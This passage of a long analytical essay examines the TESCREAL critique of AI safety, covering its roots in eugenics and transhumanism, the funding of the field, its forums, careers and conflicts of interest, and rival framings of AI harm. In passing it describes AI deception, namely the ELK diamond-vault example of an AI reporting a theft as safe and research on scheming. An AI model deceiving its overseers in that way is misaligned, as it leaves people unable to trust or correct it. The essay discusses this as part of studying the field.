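The acronym began as a convenience. Torres recalled that describing Bostrom alone meant naming nearly every movement on the list, and doing the same for each person made their draft unreadable. The paper also gives four reasons for grouping the movements: they have common roots and many of the same members; they promise paradise and warn of apocalypse; discriminatory attitudes are widespread in them; and they have great influence, partly because current and former billionaires have given them tens of billions of dollars.

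The weakest link is the one to effective altruism. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* traces that movement to the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and before them to Peter Singer. If so, it came from academic ethics and joined the other movements later. Torres finds prejudice there as well, and cites a book from the 1980s in which Singer defended infanticide for some disabled babies. That may be a strong reason to criticise Singer, but it would be a second source of the attitudes Torres objects to and doesn't show that effective altruism descends from Huxley.

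In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan grants that the label can be useful because it helps outsiders see a consensus that people inside it tend not to notice. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the world will soon become very strange and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem very similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

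Brennan objects that Torres infers what individuals must believe from premises they share in an argument. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without any interest in becoming posthuman. Many would work on pandemics or buy malaria nets whatever they thought about digital minds.

Gebru had already conceded much of this in the 2023 conversation with Torres. She said that the later movements, from rationalism onwards, do "not have to be transhumanist", and suggested that they all share the utilitarian habit of maximising something. Torres answered that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian. Taken together, these remarks imply that there is no single belief that all seven movements require. Torres also defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of them, which would include someone who reads LessWrong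 and gives to malaria charities but rejects transhumanism.

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, criticise the label from the left. They call Gebru and Torres's method "conspiracy analysis" because, they say, it links people, donors and institutions and presents them as a single reactionary force. They share some of the critics' dislike of Silicon Valley's rich. But they argue that each of these philosophies also has a progressive wing, which the critics ignore, and that condemning them all discourages the left from thinking about the future when it badly needs to. They were still making this argument on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025).

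"Conspiracy" is too strong a word, because a conspiracy needs secret coordination. Gebru and Torres rely largely on published books and open donations, and they say that many people working on AGI don't hold these views or know how close they are to them. The existence of a progressive wing is a better objection. If socialists and libertarians can both be transhumanists, then transhumanism doesn't imply a particular politics, and a critic has to show which members held which attitudes. The bundle is a good description of who knew, funded and influenced whom, but a much less reliable guide to what any one of those people thinks.

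### The race to build AGI and the field that fears it

Gebru and Torres's central claim is that the seven movements explain why companies set out to build AGI in the first place, though Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits. Gebru said she found a "direct link" when she read an early book on AGI by Goertzel, who gave AGI its name and wanted to create beings that were no longer human. Torres adds that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, also co-founded two organisations that work on existential risk.

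This is good evidence about the founding of some companies. It explains less about the goal itself, because *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites a 1955 text for the ambition of human-level machine intelligence, more than thirty years before the Extropians. It also explains less as investment grows, because an investor who expects AGI to be worth trillions of dollars doesn't need a theory about posthumans to fund it.

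The paper makes a different claim about safety, accusing companies of calling themselves "AI safety" organisations while they create unsafe products, gather power and avoid responsibility for harm they have already done. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by the research institute that Gebru founded, repeats this charge. The charge concerns how companies use the word "safety", and it could be true whatever the word's history. It hardly applies to a researcher who wants the same companies to stop.

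Torres goes further in the *Truthdig* article, claiming that longtermists pioneered AI safety. By Torres's own account, the word "longtermism" dates from 2017, though some people held the view earlier. The field's descent from transhumanism is well supported, but its descent from eugenics depends on the looser connection through Huxley. Globaia, which has turned the paper into an online guide, distinguishes the two subjects in a note and says the claim is about the race to build AGI.

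Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build well-defined systems for particular purposes, because such systems can be properly tested. Engineers testing a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays know what inputs it will receive and what a right answer looks like. They can measure its mistakes separately for men and women, or for old and new scanners. Nobody can list all the uses of a system that is supposed to do anything, so it may do well on a thousand tasks and still fail dangerously on one that nobody tested.

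None of this depends on the history of eugenics. It also overlaps with what Yudkowsky and Soares now want, since a world of purpose-built programs would contain no superintelligence. But a narrow purpose isn't enough to make a system safe. The Dutch algorithm that flagged childcare claims had one well-defined task and was still unfair. Its narrow purpose would have made the unfairness easier to test for, but someone still had to run the test and care about the result.

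### One number for intelligence

The strongest intellectual link between eugenics and AI safety is the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that some have more of than others, and that it would be good to increase it. IQ tests made this idea look scientific. Psychologists found that people who do well on one puzzle tend to do well on others, and they summed up each person's performance in one score. First-wave eugenicists used such scores to decide who should have children.

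Stephen Cave's *The Problem with Intelligence* traces how people have used the concept of intelligence to justify patriarchy, colonial rule and scientific racism, and suggests that this history still influences hopes and fears about AI. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) calls human intelligence an ill-defined concept, based on race science and on the belief that one number can represent a person's abilities. Wang and Baker argue that people once inferred intelligence from physical traits and genes, and that digital technology now gives the idea new forms.

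AI safety's arguments don't all need a single scale. The table below gives invented marks out of ten for a person and two machines.

| | Mathematics | Persuasion | Nursing | Total | Total if nursing counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Machine A | 9 | 6 | 2 | 17 | 19 |
| Machine B | 9 | 8 | 7 | 24 | 31 |

Whether Machine A is more intelligent than the person depends on how much nursing counts, and no measurement can settle that. Machine B is ahead of the person on every task, so it is more intelligent however the tasks are weighted. Good likewise defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so his definition doesn't need an IQ scale. The term "human-level" AI is much harder to justify, because real systems have long looked more like Machine A.

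The field's best defence is that many AI researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. A chess program has no IQ, but it reliably wins at chess. A machine that was equally good at making money, writing software and persuading people would be dangerous if it pursued the wrong goals, whatever psychologists conclude about IQ. *Against TESCREALISM* makes a similar reply to a critic who thought the fear of AI depended on ranking beings by intelligence. It argues that the danger comes from goals, because almost any goal would give a superintelligence a reason to remove humanity.

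The defence works, but anyone comparing machines by this ability still has to decide which goals count. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, describes AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". That definition doesn't use IQ, but it gives no weight to unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children or an elderly parent. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that any idea of AGI involves such value judgements, and warns that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, may treat the idea as more uniform than it is.

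AI safety also broke with eugenics on the moral significance of intelligence. Eugenicists thought that more intelligent people were worth more and should have more influence over the future. In his 1998 argument with Yudkowsky, Bostrom insisted that a being could be both extremely intelligent and wicked, and much of the field's theory starts from that claim. If intelligence made a being good or entitled it to rule, nobody would have to worry about superintelligence. The successionists, who think humanity should make way for a cleverer species, are much closer to the eugenicists' view.

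Even so, thinking of intelligence as one quantity can hide other factors that matter. Jaiswal observes that hunger, war and climate change don't persist simply because people lack intelligence, since ending them takes cooperation and changes to whole systems. Someone who expects a superintelligence to solve them may be mistaking a conflict of interests for a hard puzzle. Focusing on intelligence alone can also exaggerate the danger of AI. A brilliant machine with no money, passwords or allies can do very little, so the danger depends heavily on what companies and governments connect it to. AI safety researchers answer that a clever enough machine would get these things by persuasion or theft. They may be right, but their argument then has to cover banks, passwords and people as well as intelligence.

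The people who help make AI or are affected by it are also easy to overlook, and a graph of rising machine intelligence doesn't show them. Models run in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, and they learn from material that people have written and labelled. Gebru and Torres argue that the pursuit of AGI exploits some of those workers, and that its environmental harm falls hardest on marginalised groups.

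### What companies count as harm

Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro apply the charge to AI safety in *Whose Safety?*, published in November 2026. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West took one kind of person, the prosperous white man, to stand for all of humanity. Silva and Oduro think AI safety repeats this when it treats some people's suffering as a catastrophe and other people's as only bias. They cite Gebru and Torres for the claim that the field has roots in eugenics.

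Their first evidence is the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish. If tests show that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example, these frameworks require the company to add safeguards. Most have similar requirements for cyberattacks and loss of human control. But if tests show that a model systematically ranks Black job applicants lower, most frameworks require nothing, although the law might. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

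They then used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and said in advance which results would prove them wrong. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, and in 2025 they outnumbered ethics papers 1,282 to 1,213. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

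The last result depends partly on the definitions. Silva and Oduro counted papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless they treated it mainly as a problem of advanced AI, which kept many of the papers most likely to discuss race out of the safety group. They acknowledge this and add a test that doesn't depend on how the papers were classified. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others had found that filters for toxic language, a standard safety measure, worked badly for speakers of African American English. This is their most persuasive finding, because a safety measure that harms the people it should protect is a safety problem on almost any definition.

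However, their data show what the field studies, but not why. Researchers may have sent papers about race to the fairness conferences that already existed. Computer scientists in general may also prefer problems they can measure in the laboratory. Silva and Oduro did not check how often papers on the reliability of ordinary software mention race. If those papers rarely mention it either, descent from transhumanism can't be the main explanation.

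Another of their results fits poorly with the claim that the field descends from eugenics. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception by AI systems, their dangerous capabilities or biological risk. One would expect more such papers if fear of extinction determined what researchers publish. Work on interpreting and training models, which is far more common, could serve the same purpose indirectly. But the figure also suggests that conferences reward work that can be tested on a benchmark, which could keep out papers on both extinction and racism.

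The statements Silva and Oduro quote from prominent people are better evidence of motive. Asked about biometric surveillance and other dangers, the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said that other issues would "cease to even matter" once everyone was extinct. Geoffrey Hinton called being replaced as the "apex intelligence" a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Both men rank harms by size, as Bostrom did, whereas eugenicists ranked people. Ranking harms can still neglect the same communities, because a minority's losses will always look small beside everyone's, but that neglect has a different cause and needs a different counterargument.

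### What members believe now

The evidence on whether people in these movements still hold eugenic attitudes consists mostly of examples. Torres says that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, a political scientist whose writing on race and IQ many critics consider racist. Torres also repeats a former effective altruist's report that leaders of the movement once tested a system for scoring members that deducted points for an IQ below 120. If that report is accurate, it is a clear case of people ranking each other by a single number.

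Such cases justify criticism of the people involved, but they can't show how common the attitude is. *Against TESCREALISM* reports that 72% of effective altruists place themselves on the left or centre-left. That counts against calling the movement right-wing, but it is weak evidence about beliefs on heredity, since some early eugenicists were also on the left. Finding out how common the attitude is would require asking AI safety researchers and other computer scientists the same questions about intelligence, race and disability.

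Brennan thinks the disagreement with Torres is really about facts, since someone who expects AI to cause human extinction within thirty years will worry about it, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. That describes many researchers fairly, but a forecast can't settle whether a company's safety framework should have a trigger for racial discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere included one without giving up their concern about catastrophe.

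## How money, forums and careers turned ideas into institutions

Most people who work on AI safety in 2026 met the field's ideas through a website, a student club, a careers adviser or an employer. Most never posted on the Extropians' mailing list, which opened before some of them were born. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania and asks why students like these are determined to rescue humanity from AI. The people who built and funded such places had views about which dangers mattered.

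### A community that produces knowledge

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, and four colleagues published "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of the online journal First Monday. They argue that overlapping groups of effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community".

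*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) uses "epistemic community" in its usual sense of a network of experts whose recognised competence gives them authority over some area of policy. The atmospheric scientists who advised governments on the ozone layer are a standard example. Ahmed and her colleagues instead define the term by shared values and ways of producing knowledge, so a group can qualify before outsiders accept its members as experts. Their definition suits AI safety because people in the field held firm views for years about machines that nobody had built.

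Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues began their research in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a charity that Sam Bankman-Fried financed through his cryptocurrency exchange. In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed recalls that the people they found had mostly studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and had read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. The team then analysed four places where the AI safety community makes and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

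A study that starts from one movement's fund will mostly find people connected with that movement, and would miss an engineer who tests the brakes on a driverless car. The study is therefore better evidence of how this community renews itself than of how much work on safe AI comes from it.

Critics of a closed community can become insular too, especially when they have trouble publishing elsewhere, and the special issue was somewhat insular itself. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that several of the papers had struggled to find a publisher. Earlier reviewers had objected to the papers' criticism of computer scientists and to their discussion of power. The contributors ended up reviewing each other's work.

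### Four ways to hand on a problem

LessWrong is the most important of the forums. Yudkowsky started it in 2009 with a long series of essays on reasoning, most of which he had first written for Overcoming Bias. From 2010 he also published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction with chapters that directed readers to the site. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter said they had found the site through the story. LessWrong also introduced people to effective altruism. In a 2014 survey, 31% of effective altruists said they had first heard of the movement there, though by 2020 the figure was 8.2%.

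Readers who came for the wizard fiction also found the essays, which treat a mind as something that has goals and pursues them more or less well. This view leads readers more naturally to ask what goals a very capable machine would have than who owns it. A trace of the Extropians' libertarian politics has also survived. In a 2023 survey of 558 users, 25% called themselves libertarians, compared with 32% who were liberals and 22% who were social democrats.

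In 2018 LessWrong's operators opened the AI Alignment Forum for technical work. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a new member must first earn "significant trust" from existing ones, usually by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in AI alignment isn't enough. The rule keeps out cranks, but it also lets people who already share an idea of good work decide who else can join.

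Career advice reaches people before they have chosen a field. The charity 80,000 Hours tells people which careers would do the most good, and it has made advanced AI its main concern. Its advice to a student therefore already includes a judgment about the world's worst danger. Recruiting others also has an obvious appeal. *Why field builders need more skin in the game* describes the idea that anyone who brings in two people like themselves has multiplied their impact, and calls it a "pyramid scheme argument". If everyone acted on it, nobody would be left to do the research.

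Forecasting the dates that the Extropians had argued about became paid work. Around 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy set up a team to examine the beliefs behind its spending. Joe Carlsmith, who later led the team, remembers its hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) cites Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors" as an example of the team's work.

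Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and then asked when somebody could afford it. In a simplified version, suppose the training takes 10³⁰ operations and a dollar buys 10¹⁸, so it would cost a trillion dollars. If nobody will pay more than $10 billion, the price has to fall a hundredfold, which takes about 13 years if it halves every two years. Vinge had made a rougher comparison between computers and brains in 1993, so this kind of reasoning is recognisably inherited, though Cotra's version was far more careful. Her central estimate in 2020 was around 2050, and two years later she openly revised it to around 2040.

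Open Philanthropy paid for the forecast on which its grants depended, so it was partly evaluating its own work. If the team had concluded that advanced AI was centuries away, Open Philanthropy would have had a reason to spend its money elsewhere. But Open Philanthropy asked about timing, speed and danger, and a different funder might have asked who would profit.

Research papers are the third of Ahmed's sites. Much of the field's work appears on LessWrong or as preprints, which researchers post without waiting for reviewers. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Researchers outside universities gave David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, other reasons: everybody they wanted to talk to already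 worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy.

Speed is risky when nobody outside checks the work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. With only ten papers and one judge, the true share with outside checks could be as high as about 28%, but even that would be low for a field whose claims may determine whether a company releases a dangerous model.

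A group of researchers who take AI risk seriously has compared research on scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its users, with the ape language experiments of fifty years ago. Psychologists who badly wanted chimpanzees to talk read sentences into their gestures. The researchers warned that people who expect AI to go rogue may similarly over-interpret an odd output. Most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors.

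The prize competitions show most clearly how a sponsor passes on its way of framing a problem. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI, offered prizes for ideas about "eliciting latent knowledge". In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while the diamond's owner watches through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI's internal predictions reflect the theft, but the AI may still tell the owner that the diamond is safe, because he trained it by rewarding answers that looked right to people watching the camera. The center asked entrants for a training method that would make the AI report what it had detected.

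The centre received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but nobody won the larger prizes of $50,000 and $100,000 for a solution. It defined the danger as a machine that its owner can't check, and the remedy as a better training method, which a clever person might find with pencil and paper. A proposal that nobody should put such a machine in charge of the vault would have been off topic. It is reasonable for one competition to be this narrow, but it becomes a problem if a field's only competitions are for training methods.

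The Future Fund ran a more open contest that autumn. It published its own estimates of when AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in disaster, and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change them substantially in either direction. A sceptic could have won by showing that the danger was tiny, but would still have had to argue about the probability of catastrophe. The fund collapsed before it could pay any winners.

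### Who paid

A single rich donor made a large difference to the Singularity Institute in its early years. Peter Thiel's foundation gave it about $1.6 million in all, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, became another important supporter. Later gifts were far larger.

| Date | Source of the money | Sum | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly before 2015 | Thiel's foundation | About $1.6 million | Singularity Institute |
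| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $30 million over three years | OpenAI, then a non-profit |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | Reported at $665 million | Future of Life Institute |
| 2021 | Tallinn and other investors | $124 million | Anthropic, for shares |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $132 million by the end of June | Many causes, including AI |
| 2022 | Bankman-Fried and other investors | $580 million | Anthropic, for shares |
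| January 2024 to late 2025 | Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | More than $205 million | Groups working on the transition to advanced AI |

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, gets its money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Transformer, the source of the $205 million figure, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which it disclosed in an article about how few people fund the field.

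The largest known gift in the field's history owed a good deal to luck. Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made it in Shiba Inu, a joke currency that people had sent him unasked. The gift's reported value is more than three times what Coefficient Giving spent on AI over nearly two years, though the price of such a coin can fall sharply while its owner is selling. It went to the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups most willing to campaign in public, which later organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

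The FTX Future Fund gave out money very quickly. Ahmed told Hendrix that some of its grants freed computer science professors from teaching to do research, and that the professors treated the money as just another grant and didn't ask about the ideas behind it. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, nine months after the fund opened. The exchange's administrators later tried to recover about $5 million from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and had put some of the money towards a conference venue in Berkeley.

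Donors also funded work outside research. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Carla Zoe Cremer, who was once close to the movement, lists think tanks, news outlets and the Future of Humanity Institute among the beneficiaries. Metcalf told Hendrix that non-profits with ties to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and wondered which other views of AI that money was crowding out. Ahmed sees nothing unusual in this approach, since foundations of every kind pay for research, polls and policy advice. In her view, this community used existing institutions as intended.

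Philanthropic money influenced which problems could support a career. The scholarly chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* finds that this philanthropy is unusually focused on technical problems rather than social ones. It also notes that a charity trying to prevent a future catastrophe may never learn whether it chose well, a difficulty few charities face. A charity that hands out mosquito nets, for example, can count cases of malaria. Without that kind of feedback, donors' first ideas about the problem can last a long time.

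The Future of Humanity Institute gave some of those ideas a base at Oxford. Bostrom's arguments had circulated on mailing lists and in a transhumanist journal before Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence*. The institute employed Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, and Allan Dafoe's research group on AI governance began there. By the time Oxford closed the institute in April 2024, after years of friction between the institute and the philosophy faculty, its former staff had moved to other institutes and AI companies.

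### From warning about it to building it

Émile Torres told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all "emerged directly out of the TESCREAL movement". Torres is a committed critic, but people on the other side also provide good evidence for much of this claim. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about a man who wanted his company shut down, so I give the remark somewhat less weight.

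The part about DeepMind fits what others have reported. In 2010 two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met Thiel through the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, and he became one of their first investors. Legg had publicly argued with Yudkowsky about safety two years earlier. Such contact, when a company is looking for money, is much stronger evidence of influence than a shared vocabulary.

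OpenAI started in 2015 with backing from Elon Musk and others who had read Bostrom. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its announcement that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 to start Anthropic.

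People still disagree about whether Anthropic is an effective altruist organization. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls it "basically an EA organization" and describes Dario Amodei as one of the first effective altruists. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) also presents him as a key figure in the movement's early days, but reports that he now denies any link. It is easier to establish who led the company's first two large funding rounds. Tallinn led one and Bankman-Fried led the other.

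Torres also thinks that without these movements almost nobody would be talking about AGI today. But the goal of building AGI is older than the movements, and Google's researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017 for ordinary research and business reasons. The movements more plausibly affected which companies scaled up that design first, and they help explain why several of those companies warned about extinction while doing so.

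### When the inspectors know the builders

The network that began with a few people worried about AI now includes their employers, funders and the organisations that test their models. Transformer gives METR as an example. METR's founder and several researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. METR began as a project of Christiano's centre. Christiano went on to lead safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and his spouse was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

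None of this is evidence that anyone has acted dishonestly, and Transformer's sources said that people generally handle such conflicts in good faith. Close relationships are often common in small fields. University scientists marry each other often enough to have a name, the "two-body problem", for the difficulty of finding two jobs in one town, though one partner rarely decides whether the other's product is safe.

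Friendship can also narrow what people study. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what individual parts of a neural network do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the recent enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributed that enthusiasm partly to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing, an older academic field, complained that newcomers kept rediscovering methods the field already had.

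Outside critics have trouble getting a hearing. Cremer found that by 2021 disagreeing with the movement's core assumptions had become "rather exhausting". Ahmed kept meeting people in effective altruist T-shirts who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. That kind of affection makes a movement awkward to argue with. Critics may not even be present. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* felt that even a conference meant for both AI safety and AI ethics leaned towards safety, because "the safety groups have money and presence".

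Anthropic's IPO has made the financial conflict much larger. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) describes how the company's first day of trading, 19 November 2026, created a group of millionaires and billionaires, many of them effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published the same day, argues that effective altruists can't lead the opposition to AI companies because they are too entangled with them and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. Williams wants "humanists" to lead it instead.

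The argument about money holds even if everyone involved is sincere. Suppose a woman leaves Anthropic with $4 million in shares and joins a charity that tests the company's models. She comes to believe that governments should ban the training of more powerful models, which might halve the value of her shares and cost her $2 million. She may campaign for the ban anyway, and people in this movement have given away larger sums. Now suppose that the charity's main donors also made their money from the company. The same fall in share value would reduce the charity's budget, her colleagues' salaries and the grants of most of the people who might review her work. She could then start to see the ban as impractical without anyone telling her to keep quiet.

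Effective altruists may still oppose the companies. Some of the loudest calls for a halt come from Yudkowsky's institute, which belongs to the same social world. Giving shares to charity can also weaken the financial tie, if the charity sells them quickly. The danger is greatest for organisations that hold shares, depend on people who do, or need a company's permission to test its models.

### Why they didn't use the universities

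The field's defenders say it built its own institutions because the existing ones didn't want it. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". A doctoral student in 2010 who wanted to write about superintelligence would have struggled to find a supervisor, a journal or a grant. Federal agencies still have limited interest in such work.

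This explains how the separate world began better than it justifies keeping it, since AI safety is now, by Saphra's account, a "super, super hot topic" among students. Researchers who avoid peer review aren't simply being arrogant, because reviewers in computer science are often overworked and some have begun delegating their reviews to ChatGPT. But Navaie's proposals, such as independent replication and published records of uncertainty, don't require a journal, and a rich foundation could fund them now.

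The usual defence of working inside the companies is that it brings influence. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, a job someone else would have done if he hadn't. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique on LessWrong, first gives the company's case. Commercial success gets it a hearing from governments, and its example has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. If it leads the race, it could also stop near the end and use its lead for safety research. CA23 thinks the lead will probably be less than a month, which is very little time to solve a problem people have worked on since 2000.

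OpenAI has already provided one test of influence from within. In November 2023 its board, which included two directors with ties to effective altruism, dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them with valuable shares at stake, and he was back within a week. The two directors lost their seats. They had as much formal power as anyone inside a company could have, but it did little for them once employees and investors opposed them. The dispute was not openly about safety, so it is an imperfect test, but it should worry anyone who relies on a board to restrain a company.

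Influence on ordinary decisions is harder to judge. A safety researcher who persuades a company to delay a release by a month leaves little evidence of her influence, and nobody can observe what the company would have done without her. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* doubts that there is clear evidence of any good effect on the course of AI, and adds that *2001* and *The Terminator* had spread the idea of dangerous machines long before. Films did make the fear familiar, but the safety tests that companies now run did not come from them, though how much difference those tests have made is open to question.

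### A bigger and more mixed field

AI safety has grown beyond the original network, and some newcomers must have found it by routes other than Harry Potter fan fiction. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field on LessWrong, estimated in September 2025 that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full time, roughly 600 of them on technical problems. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and it became nearly as hard to enter as Harvard.

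Governments now employ AI safety researchers too. More than ten countries belong to an international network of AI safety institutes, backed by over $500 million, and Britain's institute has tested more than 30 leading models. Government institutes don't depend on a donor's theory of the future, but ministers can change their priorities, as Britain's did in 2025 when they replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". The institutes also need people who know how to test advanced AI, and in the early years many of these people, including Christiano, came from the existing AI safety community. Public money has weakened that community's control over the subject more than its influence on how people approach it.

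Labels are a poor guide to how far the change has gone, because someone who stops calling themselves an effective altruist may keep the same friends, employer and opinions. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill reports that some people regard his movement as a relic, and proposes that it widen its work to subjects such as the concentration of human power.

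People also have new reasons to distance themselves from effective altruism, a movement that began in 2009 with a pledge to give away a tenth of one's income. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that American officials have attacked the movement to discredit fears about AI. The Department of War's phrase was "Americanism, not effective altruism." Such attacks encourage people to hide connections that outsiders have good reason to ask about.

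Money may now be concentrating again while the workforce spreads out. Compact's hostile essay *Misanthropic Altruism* puts spending by six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism at $1.25 billion in 2025, although such grantmakers also fund work on global health and animal welfare. Torres expects the movement to gain billions more when Anthropic goes public. If so, a charity that wants to test or criticise AI companies will have more potential donors than it had ten years ago, and a larger share of them will own stock in an AI company.

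## Other framings of harm from AI and whether they were pushed aside

Donors worried about advanced AI have paid for much of AI safety's growth. Critics say that this money, and the attention it attracted, pushed aside other accounts of AI's dangers. Four such accounts differ on what goes wrong, who is responsible and what would help. Three come from AI ethics, political economy and safety engineering. The fourth is a theory that people could slowly lose their influence over society without any machine rebelling.

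### A death on the night shift

Suppose a hospital group buys an AI system that predicts which patients will get worse overnight. Its developers trained it on old records, counting a patient as getting worse if doctors had moved them to intensive care. Managers use the predictions to decide how many nurses each ward needs, and they cut the night staff by a quarter. A nurse can overrule a prediction but has to justify doing so on a form. One night a man who speaks little English becomes seriously ill. The system has rated him as low risk, the only nurse on the ward is busy with someone else, and he dies before she reaches him.

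An alignment researcher would look first at what the system learned to predict. The hospital wanted to know who would become ill, but the developers trained the system on records of who went to intensive care. Perhaps doctors had often missed the symptoms of patients who couldn't describe them in English. Those patients would then have gone to intensive care less often than others who were equally ill, and the system would have learned to underestimate their risk. The researcher would say that the developers should have trained it on a better measure of illness and tested it on patients like this man before any hospital relied on it, which might well have saved him.

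### Who bears the mistakes

An AI ethics researcher would find the same flaw but ask why it harmed this patient rather than another. Roytburg and Miller trace AI ethics to critical theory, the social study of science and applied ethics. They say AI safety researchers often blame a failure on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame a larger system of people and machines that repeats old inequalities on a bigger scale. Doctors in this hospital were already giving worse care to patients who spoke little English, and the software spread this pattern to every ward.

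The hospital and the developer are responsible, and regulators should hold them to account. They should publish the system's error rates for different groups of patients, tell patients that software is rating them, and give them a way to challenge the rating. Patients should also have a say in whether the hospital uses the system at all.

Fairness is hard to measure. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) describe how the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of pretrial detention software encouraged research on the subject. They also point out that some definitions of fairness can't all hold at once.

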